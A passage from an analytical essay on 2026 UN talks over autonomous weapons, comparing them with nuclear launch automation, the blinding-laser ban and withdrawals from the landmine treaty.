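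The experts adopted their report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the report still affirmed the need for human control and judgment, but blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. References to predictability, reliability and traceability disappeared. The draft provision that came closest to reserving a decision for people was a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Russia and the United States forced that out too, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation.

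In November the parties met to decide what to do with the report. Løvold, who wanted a treaty, describes the last night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

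The resulting mandate is for the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States left the decision on whether it will be binding for after the drafting, according to the legal news service Jurist. Any party will still be able to block a binding version at that point.

### The reasons each side gives

Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on killer robots, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters and only about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

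The United States prefers voluntary norms. At a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the US delegate argued that experts needed more time to work out how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they follow those laws. Russia's delegate said he had seen no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already covers these weapons. He also said that they could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

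Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody wrote the existing laws of war with machine targeting in mind. Austria fears that without a treaty, each country will interpret those laws in its own way. Panama argued that without human control it may be impossible to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

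Russia is right that attacking civilians is illegal whether a person or a program picks the target, but the dispute is about who has to pick it, and existing rules don't directly settle that. Russia's claim that machines would do less harm could turn out to be true of some weapons. That claim is a reason to test them, but not to let each state define human control for itself. A government with that freedom could count one officer watching 500 drones as human control.

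The reasons governments give in public may not be their main ones. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, thinks that military advantage and great-power status matter most. A government will refuse a treaty if it expects a large advantage from automating, or if it would accept mutual restraint but doesn't trust its rivals. Both kinds of government would give similar speeches in Geneva, but better inspection could win over the distrustful one and might make no difference to the one seeking an advantage.

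Support for voluntary pledges has also fallen. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries signed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor. These pledges had no inspectors or penalties, so fear of being caught can hardly explain the decline.

Supporters could try to bypass the veto through Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties require a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends this as a fallback. The conference could not force Russia or the United States to sign the resulting treaty. A treaty without them might still discourage exports and put political pressure on their allies, but neither country would learn from it what the other was doing.

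### Nuclear launch

Rival states are most likely to reach an agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement isn't legally binding and includes no way to check compliance. In the US, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would ban AI from making launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association points out that the ban would not cover the use of AI in nuclear targeting. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use.

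The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would activate it in a crisis, and it would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check its links to the military command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact with the command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

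Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still on duty. Outsiders don't know how it works today, or how free the officers would be to refuse.

Restraint is easier with nuclear launch decisions because automating them offers so little. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it gains almost nothing by deciding in one second instead of ten minutes, but a mistake could destroy it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Automation doesn't save money either, since launch decisions require very few people. Rulers also have a selfish reason to keep the power to launch in their own hands.

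In the table, *T* would fall below 3, and the payoff for being the only state to keep humans would rise from 0 to above 1. Each state would then keep humans whatever its rival did, without enforcement or assurance. The promise by Biden and Xi is therefore likely to last, but it is weak evidence that rivals can give up something they want.

A country that fears losing its leaders and most of its missiles in a surprise attack has more reason to automate, and that fear led to Perimeter. Some people involved with the system argued that it reduced the danger of war, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was doubtful.

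Human control in name only seems a greater danger than an automatic launch. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning. If AI has already judged the attack real, chosen the targets and recommended a response, the president may do little more than agree. Both the 2024 statement and a ban that covers only the launch decision would permit this.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, a ban that the convention's supporters often cite as a precedent. Such weapons already existed. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn, and a Chinese company had recently put one on the market. The ban has no inspectors, but there is still no good evidence that any army has used such weapons on a large scale.

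Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Rifles could already stop enemy soldiers, and armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. The ban also helped protect their own soldiers' eyes. A breach would leave evidence, because army doctors would soon notice soldiers arriving with the same burns on their retinas. By contrast, a soldier killed by a drone has the same wounds whether a person or a program selected him.

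The laser ban shows that consensus can produce a lasting prohibition without any inspection, but it covered a weapon that armies could easily do without. The ban offers some support for a narrow rule, such as the prohibition that ICRC (2026) recommends on autonomous weapons that target people directly. That support is limited because a drone that can still find soldiers when jammed is useful in a way that blinding lasers were not.

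### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine is a simple autonomous weapon. It explodes when somebody steps on it, and nobody decides at that moment whether that person should die. The 1997 treaty banning such mines comes close to reserving that decision for a human. It lets a soldier set off a Claymore mine by hand, but forbids the same mine with a tripwire.

The treaty's history also resembles the present dispute. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on weaker limits on mines, so governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

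In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their governments argued that the threat had grown and that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Ukraine, already at war, said it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in.

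The five governments left the treaty openly, after giving the required six months' notice, so detection played no part. In the terms used for domestic law, this was repeal, not cheating. For years they had kept a promise that Russia never made, which put them in the cell of the table where one side restrains itself alone. That was tolerable while an attack seemed unlikely. Even daily inspections confirming that every member was obeying the treaty would not have made Finland any safer from Russia, which had never joined.

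Members of the mine ban destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the great majority have stayed in the treaty. But most of those that stayed don't expect an invasion. If 100 states signed a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States, the members with the most dangerous neighbours would have the same reason to leave as the states that left the mine ban.

An army that keeps its drones but promises not to let them choose targets could go back on that promise with a software update, which is faster than what Finland has to do. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, so it has to make or buy new ones. A treaty could slow an army down by requiring members to leave target-recognition computers out of their drones, and inspectors could check that they had. That would reassure a rival, but a state that complied would be slow to respond if the rival cheated, so the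 states most afraid of attack would be the least likely to accept such a treaty.
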